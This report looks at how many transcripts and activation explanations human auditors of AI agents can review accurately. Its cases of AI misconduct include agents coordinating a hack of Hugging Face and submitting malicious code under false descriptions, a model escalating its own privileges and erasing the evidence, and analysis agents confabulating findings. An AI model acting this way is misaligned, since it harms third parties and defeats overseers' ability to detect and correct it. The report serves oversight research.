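# How much machine-generated explanation human auditors can meaningfully review

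## What auditors read and how their accuracy is measured

An AI agent (a large language model that can run programs, browse the web and send messages on its own) usually writes out some reasoning before it acts, leaves a log of its actions, and can write a summary afterwards. Researchers have also built tools that turn a model's internal activity into English. Such text is a *machine explanation* when it gives the reason for a model's action or describes what the model was processing. Companies, government institutes and outside evaluators read machine explanations to find out whether a system is behaving as its developers intended. They have far more of this text than they can read, so it matters how much a person can review before they stop noticing problems.

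An auditor, or *reviewer*, has a queue of 1,000 items, most of them harmless. Each item contains a *transcript*, which is the full record of one AI session (its messages, written reasoning and actions), and any explanations other tools have produced about that session. The auditor flags any item that shows signs of deception, a hidden aim or rule-breaking, and passes the rest.

Real queues can be much worse. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another used a shared message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three investigators, two from the evaluation nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts, most of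 them very long, often many millions of tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Split evenly, that is about 72 transcripts per person per day. A single session can also be too much for one reader. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a research agent generated 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work it delegated to sub-agents. The paper calls this difficulty a human attention bottleneck, meaning that reviewer time cannot grow in proportion to the volume of transcripts.

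### The text in the queue

*Written reasoning*, or chain of thought, is the text a model generates before it answers or acts. It can be surprisingly frank. One of the agents in the Hugging Face case wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

*Action logs* record the commands an agent ran, the tools it used and the results. These logs are evidence rather than explanation, but reviewers rarely see one without the other. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gives an AI auditor transcripts in which each message is a block under its sender's role, with the reasoning labeled and every tool call shown with its arguments.

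The remaining material starts from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A machine explanation made from activations rather than visible output is an *internal explanation*. *Labels for internal features* are one form. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into recurring components, called features, and a person or another model works out what each one represents by studying the passages that activate it most. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, refined the Jacobian lens, which similarly reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. *Translations of activations* are easier to read because they are whole sentences. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, produce such translations.

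The last kind of material is *reports by auditing agents*, AI systems that read the other material and write up what they found. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the AI raises flags and a human auditor confirms or dismisses each one. This is attractive because a harmful statement may take up one sentence of an otherwise reasonable reply, and a person reading many replies can easily overlook it. But auditors then have to read the reports too. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that the investigators found hard to spot-check. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts, an example of *confabulation*, a plausible but false statement in a machine explanation.

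### Why people read it at all

Developers typically use one advanced AI agent to watch another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Most monitoring therefore does not involve a person. People get involved later. Monitoring can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains, and after an incident someone has to establish what happened.

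The Hugging Face case also gives a reason not to leave the reading to software. METR's analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did a small share of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that the analysis agents often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One agent in the attack used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocuous description, and the analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies in the analysis, but was not confident it would have detected them.

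Written reasoning offers a view of intent that a log of actions does not. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommend monitoring it for the intent to misbehave, though they accept that some misbehaviour will get through. Experiments in *Monitoring Monitorability* support this recommendation, as monitors that used written reasoning did better than monitors that had only the actions. Longer reasoning was also typically easier to monitor. This helps automatic monitors, but human auditors need more time to read the longer text.

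This source of evidence may not last. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it fragile in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) and warns that technical and commercial pressures could make it unavailable. By December 2026 there were signs of this. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term project of fully understanding how neural networks work and towards safety research likely to produce results within 18 months. One reason was that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems with no written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*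 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reports AISI's own testing, found that many properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

If a model does not write down its reasoning, a reviewer needs another way to see it, and explanations of the model's internal activity are the main candidate. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer and wrote nothing suggesting it thought the situation was staged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that translations of its activations did contain that suspicion. Anthropic already builds production monitors on tools that put internal activity into words, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

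*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) examines models that reason in *latent* form, using internal states that are never put into words. It finds that these models are not necessarily harder to monitor, depending on the task and the monitor. Training monitors on verbalised versions of the hidden steps closed the gap with the best alternative for mathematics, but not for question answering. This offers human reviewers limited reassurance, because they can read hidden steps only after a tool has put them into words, and their review then depends on the accuracy of that translation.

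### Measuring a reviewer

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 items in the queue contain a real problem. The reviewer flags 16 of those 20 and 98 of the 980 harmless items.

| | Real problem | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Passed | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all items that contain a real problem, here 2%. *Sensitivity*, or the hit rate, is the share of real problems that the reviewer flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of harmless items that the reviewer passes, here 882 of 980, or 90%. The other 10% is the false alarm rate. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged items that contain a real problem, here 16 of 114, or 14%, so about six in seven flags are wrong despite the reviewer's fairly high sensitivity and specificity.

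The cause is the low prevalence. If the queue held 200 problems instead of 20, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the reviewer would flag 160 real problems and 80 harmless items, a positive predictive value of 67%. Positive predictive value depends on the queue as well as the reviewer, so a value from one queue doesn't apply to another. The percentage of correct decisions is an even worse measure. With 20 problems in the queue, this reviewer gets 90% right, but someone who passed all 1,000 items unread would get 98%.

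Sensitivity and specificity have a weakness of their own, because a reviewer can trade one for the other. Flag more readily and both hits and false alarms go up. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, separates a reviewer's ability from this readiness. In its simplest version every item gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions from harmless items form a bell curve, and impressions from real problems form a second bell curve of the same width, further towards the suspicious end. The reviewer flags whatever falls beyond some cut-off point. *Discrimination*, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The *decision threshold*, measured by c, is how much evidence the reviewer wants before flagging:

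d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. A spreadsheet's inverse normal function computes z. For the reviewer in the table, d' is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, and c is 0.22. A d' of zero would mean the reviewer could not tell problems from harmless items. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards passing items.

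A stricter reviewer, who wants more evidence before flagging, might flag 60% of the problems and 3% of the harmless items. The z values are 0.25 and −1.88, which again gives a d' of about 2.1, but c rises to 0.81. This reviewer is as able as the first but has a higher threshold for flagging. In the example queue, they flag 12 real problems and about 29 harmless items, for a total of 41 flags against the first reviewer's 114. A third reviewer, who has stopped reading carefully, has 60% hits and 10% false alarms. Their ability has fallen, with a d' of about 1.5, yet they raise 110 flags, almost as many as the first reviewer. A supervisor who tracked only the number of flags would suspect the second reviewer and miss the third.

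These calculations assume that auditors' impressions follow bell curves, which real impressions may not. They also require enough known problems to give a precise estimate. Catching 16 of 20 known problems, for example, is compatible with a true sensitivity from roughly 58% to 92%.

### What counts as meaningful review

In the rest of this report, review is *meaningful* if measurements show that reviewers are much more likely to flag an item with a real problem than one without. The reviewer in the table is eight times as likely to do so (80% against 10%), and the stricter reviewer is twenty times as likely. A person who flags every tenth item without reading has a ratio of one and a d' of zero, but their signature looks the same on paper as any other reviewer's.

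Measuring auditors' accuracy requires items whose true status is already known, and agreement between readers is no substitute. To check their count of how often translated activations mentioned being tested, two of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with their automatic grader 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the grader classifies the text as a person would, but it cannot establish that the model believed it was in a test, which, as they acknowledge, nobody can observe directly. Pilditch and colleagues make the same point about panels of AI judges. The judges' labels can be consistent and still wrong, and only a comparison with the truth, usually an expert's validated judgement, would show whether they are correct.

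How much an audit needs to detect depends on its purpose. It may aim to find at least one instance of a problem, for example to learn whether a model ever deceives its users, or to vouch for every item, so that a pass means the item is safe. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic about using it to "*demonstrate* misalignment" but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes this remark approvingly.

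The arithmetic supports Nanda's claim. Suppose a reviewer reads a whole queue containing k problems and catches each one with probability s, the reviewer's sensitivity, independently of the others. The chance of catching at least one problem is 1 − (1 − s)^k, and the chance of catching all of them is s^k. With ten problems, a poor reviewer with a sensitivity of 30% has a 97% chance of finding at least one and about a six-in-a-million chance of finding all ten. The much better reviewer in the table has only about a 1% chance of catching all 20 problems in that queue, and would need a sensitivity of nearly 97% to have a 50% chance. In practice, misses are unlikely to be independent. If ten problems are disguised in the same way, a reviewer who misses one is likely to miss the others, so the chance of finding at least one is lower than the formula gives.

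An auditor looking for one instance of a problem can tolerate many misses and, if the problem is common, skip most of the queue, but an auditor vouching for the whole queue can do neither. METR's investigators did much of the first kind of work, establishing that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 had gone on to attack Hugging Face. They did not vouch for the whole record, and wrote that they expected their analysis to contain further errors they had not caught.

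Very few experiments have measured d', or even sensitivity, for people reading machine explanations in bulk. Most of the evidence on how well people do such reading comes from four older kinds of work: content moderation, where people decide whether posts break a platform's rules; radiology, where doctors search scans for disease; security monitoring, where analysts sort through alerts from computer networks; and code review, where programmers check one another's changes. In all four, queues are long and misses can have serious consequences, but only code reviewers routinely get an explanation from the person who produced the material.

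## How long and how reliable explanations of a model's internal activity are

Translated activations are the hardest material for an auditor to keep up with, because each translation is far longer than the thing it translates. The best-known tool for producing them, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, can generate several hundred words about a single token. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that NLAs are already in common use in audits before a model's release. In one investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had devised a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer and had then removed the evidence. The NLA's text described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

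### From activation to text and back

An NLA uses three copies of one language model. The *target* is the model under study, which researchers leave unchanged. They run text through it and record the activation at one token, a long list of numbers from one of the model's layers. The *verbalizer* receives a fixed instruction to describe this activation, with the activation inserted where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages of English. The *reconstructor* receives only the English and turns it back into a list of numbers.

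Training reduces the distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt activation ĥ:

error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations that lead to a small error, and the reconstructor learns to get closer to the original from whatever text it receives. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation exactly. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

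Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, points out that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check an explanation directly. The explanation is instead scored by how closely the activation rebuilt from it matches the original. This score does not reward clarity or truth, so training would favour garbled text if it led to better reconstruction, as happened in some early runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this by first training the verbalizer to imitate summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. A penalty during the main training then kept the verbalizer from straying too far.

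The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to continue a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The explanation for the line break between the two lines is about 230 words long, for a twelve-word prompt. It repeatedly mentions a rabbit, which suggests that the model had chosen its rhyme before it began the second line. To test this, the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, rebuilt the activation from the edited text and used it to steer the model. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time. The original explanation also quotes a line about wearing a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the prompt.

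### False claims and how to read around them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, pick out each explanation's claims about the input text and judge whether the text supported them. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, reports that for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for specific details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the explanation got the theme right but also named a chronicle that the passage does not mention.

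The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims recurring across several positions were more likely to be true. They then deleted individual claims and rebuilt the activation without them. Deleting a true claim made the reconstruction worse on average than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The explanations' writing quality declined steadily during training.

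Many false claims survive even though the process checks every explanation by rebuilding the activation from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, which it can do without describing it truthfully. Suppose a verbalizer named the same wrong king whenever a passage dealt with Korean history. The reconstructor could learn what the name stood for and rebuild the activation well, but a human reader would form a false belief.

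An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* comes close to this case. One natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, started from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false, and another started from ordinary summaries. After training, the first explained 68% of the variance and the second 70%, yet 99.3% of the first NLA's claims about the text were still wrong. The second NLA's share of accurate claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

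Even the deliberately false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and a few true words may be enough for a decent reconstruction. An NLA that learned only from the final paragraph of each summary, the one about the last token, explained 67% of the variance. If a few true words do explain the result, it is less alarming, because the method hasn't learned to encode everything in falsehoods. But training would then do little to make the more general paragraphs accurate, and readers look for themes in those paragraphs.

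Other open models give similarly poor results. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the source text, and those claims made up more than half of the words. In one example, the source text gave the real name behind a stage name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a Qwen NLA's explanation gave three wrong names. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, whereas on Claude it had stayed flat.

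The difference could come from the models or from the grading. Lek and colleagues' test was strict because even a correct statement about the model's own processing would fail if the source text did not support it. Either way, an auditor who uses a released NLA on an open model should not assume that it will be as accurate as Anthropic found on Claude.

The explanations still contain real information, though it is mixed with invented details, often in the same sentence. A model that saw only the explanations from the four released NLAs picked the true continuation of the source text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Anthropic also had an AI auditor look for the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model, without access to the data that had implanted it. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in fewer than 3% without one.

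A careful reader therefore can't assume that an explanation is accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read for themes, give more weight to a claim that recurs over several tokens, check what they can against the transcript and look for independent confirmation of the rest. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In five transcripts, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model switched to it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English alongside replies left in the original language.

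The position of a claim can matter as much as its content. In another test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, not at earlier tokens, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. An auditor who read only the explanation at the answer token would probably have flagged the transcript for the wrong reason.

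Researchers tested all these reading rules on claims about the input text, which can be checked against the text itself. Auditors mostly want to know about the model's beliefs and intentions, which cannot be checked this way, so it is only an assumption that themes and repeated claims are more reliable there too. Repetition may also be weaker evidence than it looks, since activations at neighbouring tokens come from nearly the same context and could cause the verbalizer to make the same mistake.

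Developers can reduce the falsehoods, but with some drawbacks. Bazzani and Mossing continued training an NLA for a short time with an added reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones, which substantially improved accuracy on claims they could check. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the text became vague and full of hedges. Longer training on the original objective doesn't solve the problem either. All their measures of usefulness rose during the first 100 rounds, but some later fell even as reconstruction kept improving. Lek and colleagues changed the objective so that the reconstructor had to remove noise from activations using the explanation as a guide. This limited the growth in confabulation while keeping most of the gains in usefulness.

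### How long the reading takes

The verbalizer for the Claude NLAs is limited to just under 500 tokens per explanation, or at most 375 words at the common English conversion of 0.75 words per token. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. One full-length explanation would take about 95 seconds to read. The table gives the same calculation for larger amounts.

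| What a person reads | Explanations | Words, at most | Time at 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token position | 1 | 375 | 1.6 minutes |
| Ten neighbouring positions, to look for repeated claims | 10 | 3,750 | 16 minutes |
| Fifty sampled positions | 50 | 18,750 | 79 minutes |
| Every position in a 5,000-token answer | 5,000 | 1,875,000 | 131 hours |

These are upper bounds on the amount of text, because many explanations stop short of the limit. At 230 words each, the length of the carrot example, 50 explanations would take 48 minutes to read and all 5,000 about 80 hours. The small NLAs in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* had a limit of 150 tokens, at which 50 explanations would take 24 minutes. The conversion from tokens to words may also slightly overestimate the word count, because text full of quoted fragments and broken words tends to contain fewer words per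 token than ordinary prose.

The reading speed biases the estimate in the other direction. Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute is for ordinary text, whereas an NLA explanation is a series of clipped, sometimes contradictory notes. That speed also leaves no time to compare one explanation with the next, look up a claim in the transcript or decide whether to flag the item. A real review could easily take longer than the table suggests, even though the explanations are shorter.

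Reading 50 full-length explanations for each of the 1,000 transcripts in the earlier example would take about 1,300 hours, or 33 40-hour weeks. Computing power also limits how many explanations are practical, but much less tightly than reading time does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA over every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and a person would need more than 260 hours to read the output from a transcript of that length.

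### What the researchers did instead of reading everything

To estimate how often Claude suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding the commands it sent to tools. They generated an explanation for each token, and an automated grader judged whether the explanation showed awareness of being tested. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 explanations did.

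People read only a small part of this material. The researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, fewer than four transcripts' worth. Reading even those at full length would take one person nearly five hours.

The grader's 97% agreement with the researchers is also less reassuring than it sounds, because one positive result out of 50 explanations is enough to flag a transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of harmless explanations, independently of one another, it would flag 78% of harmless transcripts. It evidently did much better on real traffic, where it flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work as aware. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. Under the same assumption of independence, a 4% rate for transcripts implies fewer than one false alarm per thousand explanations. The hand-graded sample was too small to establish a rate that low, so the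 check on ordinary transcripts was needed to show that the grader was usable.

Misses were the bigger problem. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote openly that the situation looked staged. The NLA method found this awareness in fewer transcripts than a grader that looked for such remarks in the model's responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this was because the remark takes up a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, so a random sample of 50 tokens can easily miss it. If the remark filled 50 tokens out of 5,000, such a sample would miss it about six times in ten.

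Sampling more densely might not have solved this, because explanations of tokens right next to the written remark showed no sign of awareness either. The information may not be in the activation at those positions, or the verbalizer may leave it out. A person could read a whole 5,000-token response in about 16 minutes, a fifth of the time needed to read 50 full-length explanations of it. When a model puts its suspicions into words, the transcript is shorter than the explanations and provides better evidence. The explanations are more useful when the model writes nothing down. On 7 of 16 evaluations, the NLA method found awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, although none contained a written remark.

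Bazzani and Mossing reduced the volume differently, by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and generating one explanation for the whole stretch. With stretches of 256 tokens, the longest they used in training, a 5,000-token answer would need only 20 explanations, which a person could read in about half an hour. How well averaging works depends on what the auditor is looking for. In models trained to keep a secret word, the word showed up mostly at one point in the response, and wider averaging made it steadily harder to recover. When a model had made up a fact or a status report, its activations showed signs of the fabrication throughout the invented passage, and averaging helped until the stretch grew longer than the passage. These tests used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than the ones companies audit before release, and the fabrication results varied a good deal between training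 runs. Still, an auditor who relied on averaged explanations would be more likely to notice sustained dishonesty than something that appeared only briefly in the activations.

### Ordinary agent output is already too long

Internal explanations add to the text that agents produce anyway, which at Anthropic already exceeds what staff could read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Agents' hours had overtaken employees' only in March, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half the working week.

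The average combines departments with very different reading times, which Hochstein (2026) sets out from the study's figures in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*. A week of agent output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. The study assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so its times are comparable with those in the table but slightly shorter. At Brysbaert's speed, the 424 hours would become 445.

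Those 424 hours correspond to about 8.5 million tokens a week. Each internal explanation can run to almost 500 tokens, so explaining one token in every 500 could double the amount of text. These employees are supervising their own agents, not auditing them for hidden aims, and nobody expects them to read every line. But an auditor who wanted to vouch for a week of work by one engineer's agents would start with the same amount of text.

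Wilmers and colleagues found that employees had responded by building tools to keep track of their agents and by treating monitoring as a separate job. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive sessions spent on such "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Agents still spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person. Some employees now use one agent to sort requests from the others, because it is hard to tell from a request how urgent it is. One engineer quoted by Hochstein compared the agents to children who ask for help with the same level of alarm whether they want a juice box opened or are bleeding from a cut finger.

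## Whether accuracy falls with hours of reading and with speed

The evidence is mixed on whether an auditor who reads for hours will miss more as the session goes on. Psychologists have produced a fall in detection over time, called a *vigilance decrement*, in laboratories since the 1940s. But the largest studies of working professionals, which come from breast screening, found little or no loss of detection among specialists reading hundreds of X-rays in a row. The main change was that readers raised fewer false alarms as they went on.

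### The half-hour rule

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching for submarines missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments with other tasks typically found that the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

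Mackworth recommended limiting such work to 30 minutes at a time. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* that similar rules still exist. Airport baggage screeners in Europe get a break every 20 to 30 minutes, and guidance for English cervical screening laboratories called for one every 10 to 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay closer attention had no effect.

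Explanations for the decline fall into two broad groups. Overload accounts hold that close watching uses up a limited supply of attention faster than it can recover, which fits the finding that the decline is steeper when items arrive quickly. Underload accounts hold that the task is too dull, so people's minds wander or their responses become automatic. Experiments on complexity support both. In one, people who watched three displays at once got worse from the first signal onwards, which looks like overload. In others, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, as the underload account would predict, though they missed many signals throughout.

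Researchers also disagree about whether the hit rate drops because d' falls or because the watcher's threshold rises. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions and found that d' fell in the great majority of them. Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many such results could be an artefact. When a task is easy, people make almost no false alarms, so a stricter threshold lowers the hit rate but barely changes the false-alarm rate, and the calculated d' falls even if sensitivity hasn't changed. To test this, they had people pick out words for four-legged animals and, for one group, mixed in words for other creatures, which are easy to flag by mistake. When they analysed only responses to the four-legged animals and these other creatures, the threshold rose over the session but d' did not fall. Other recent work, however, has found evidence that d' does fall, and that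 people have lapses in which they respond to nothing at all.

In 1971, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded from this literature that detection does not decline when signals stay in view, which may be the most relevant finding for auditors. Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment, so anyone who looked away missed it. A suspicious sentence in a transcript, like a shadow on an X-ray, stays in view until the reader moves on.

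### Two hundred mammograms in a row

In England, two specialists separately read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They work through batches of a few dozen women, usually in the same order. If their attention faded, both would be at their worst for the same women. To counter this, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, described a trial in which the second specialist would read the batch backwards. They hoped this would find one extra cancer for every 2,000 women.

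*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) found that having two readers work in opposite orders made almost no difference to cancer detection among 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centres. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The top of the confidence interval for the difference was 0.04 percentage points, or one extra cancer per 2,500 women, which is still less than the researchers had hoped for. Rates of recall and of disagreement between the two readers barely differed either. At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same at the 16 centres that concealed it. However, a batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes to read, so accuracy could still have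 declined later.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues looked for a fall in accuracy in the same data. Many readers had gone straight from one batch to the next, and the computer had recorded the time of every decision, so the researchers could reconstruct sessions much longer than a single batch. They counted a session as over when a reader entered nothing for 20 minutes. They analyzed data from 1,069,566 women and 360 expert readers, including cancers that were found within three years of a clear screening result. Most readers took more than two hours to read 200 cases.

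Over those 200 cases, neither the number of cancers found per thousand women nor the readers' sensitivity changed significantly. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% by the 40th case and 3.24% by the 200th. Most of the avoided recalls must have been false alarms, since readers still found about as many cancers. In a programme screening two million women a year, the overall fall would mean 28,400 fewer recalls. The mean reading time per case also fell by a quarter, from 73.7 seconds to 55.1.

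In the trial's reversed batches, a woman whose mammogram came near the start for one reader came near the end for the other. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that recall rates and reading times fell whichever order the readers worked in, so the change had to come from the readers and not from differences between the women. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared only sessions above a given length, so it was not caused by quick, strict readers choosing longer sessions.

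The researchers think readers raised their threshold for calling an area cancer, because over a session sensitivity (d') stayed roughly level while the criterion (c) went up. They borrow a model that other psychologists developed to explain why people miss a target more often when it is rare. In this model, a reader inspects one suspicious area after another, compares each with the threshold, and gives up when further searching no longer seems worthwhile. The researchers suggest that as the session goes on, the reader wants more evidence and gives up sooner.

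Both changes should make readers miss more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest two reasons why the increase is so small. Experts can sometimes sense within a quarter of a second that an image is abnormal, which directs them to the most important areas first. Readers in England also recall women very readily, so as they become stricter, they stop recalling only women with minimal signs of cancer.

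Breaks partly reversed the change. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more, and the rate then fell in both cases. The researchers therefore recommend letting experts read without interruption for as long as they choose, which is nearly the opposite of the half-hour rule.

### A small loss in Norway

A study of similar size in Norway did find a decline. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed nearly three million readings of mammograms from 610,104 women, made by 148 radiologists. The table gives their estimates of sensitivity and specificity at four points in a session. The last two columns give d' and c, calculated from those estimates.

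| Position in session | Sensitivity | Specificity | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th case | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 60th case | 87.7% | 95.2% | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| 150th case | 85.9% | 95.9% | 2.82 | 0.33 |
| 300th case | 82.4% | 96.8% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

The radiologists' ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue hardly changed over 300 cases, while their threshold rose steadily. This supports the English explanation well, but here the stricter threshold lowered sensitivity by six percentage points. False alarms fell by more in relative terms, from 5.4% of readings to 3.3%.

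The Norwegian loss warrants some caution. The study counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had caught it, so all the sensitivities are too high. At some centres, staff seem to have pointed out suspicious cases so that radiologists read them first. Backmann and colleagues excluded the first three cases of each session for this reason, but any obvious cancers that remained among the early cases would make detection appear to fall even if the radiologists read equally well throughout. The rise in missed cancers was not statistically significant on its own.

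The two countries' results are also closer than they appear. In England, the odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by an estimated 0.998 for every five further cases (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall of about 8%, though the data are compatible with anything from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. In Norway, the number of cancers found per thousand readings fell by about 10% between the 10th case and the 200th. The English study therefore rules out a very large fall in detection over two hours, but not a fall as large as Norway's.

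If the difference between the Norwegian and English results is real, reading time may explain part of it. The median Norwegian reading time fell from 35 seconds at the 10th case to 23 seconds at the 150th, and Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading accounted for 17% of the effect on detection. English readers spent longer on each case and found about twice as many cancers per thousand women, but the two countries screen at different intervals and the women's underlying risks differ.

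A shift of this size would matter more to a less able reviewer, such as the auditor in the earlier example, whose d' was about 2.1. If that auditor's c rose by 0.25, as c did in Norway over 300 cases, sensitivity would fall from 80% to 72% and false alarms from 98 to about 61. Someone looking for a single example of deception might welcome the change because it avoids about 37 pointless follow-ups, but someone vouching for the whole queue would miss one or two problems beyond the four already missed.

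### Steeper declines in the laboratory

Radiologists sometimes become less accurate during a session, at least in experiments. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six earlier laboratory studies, combining two of them, and estimated how accuracy changed between the start and end of a session. The changes below are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks the statistically significant ones.

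| Material | Cases per session | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
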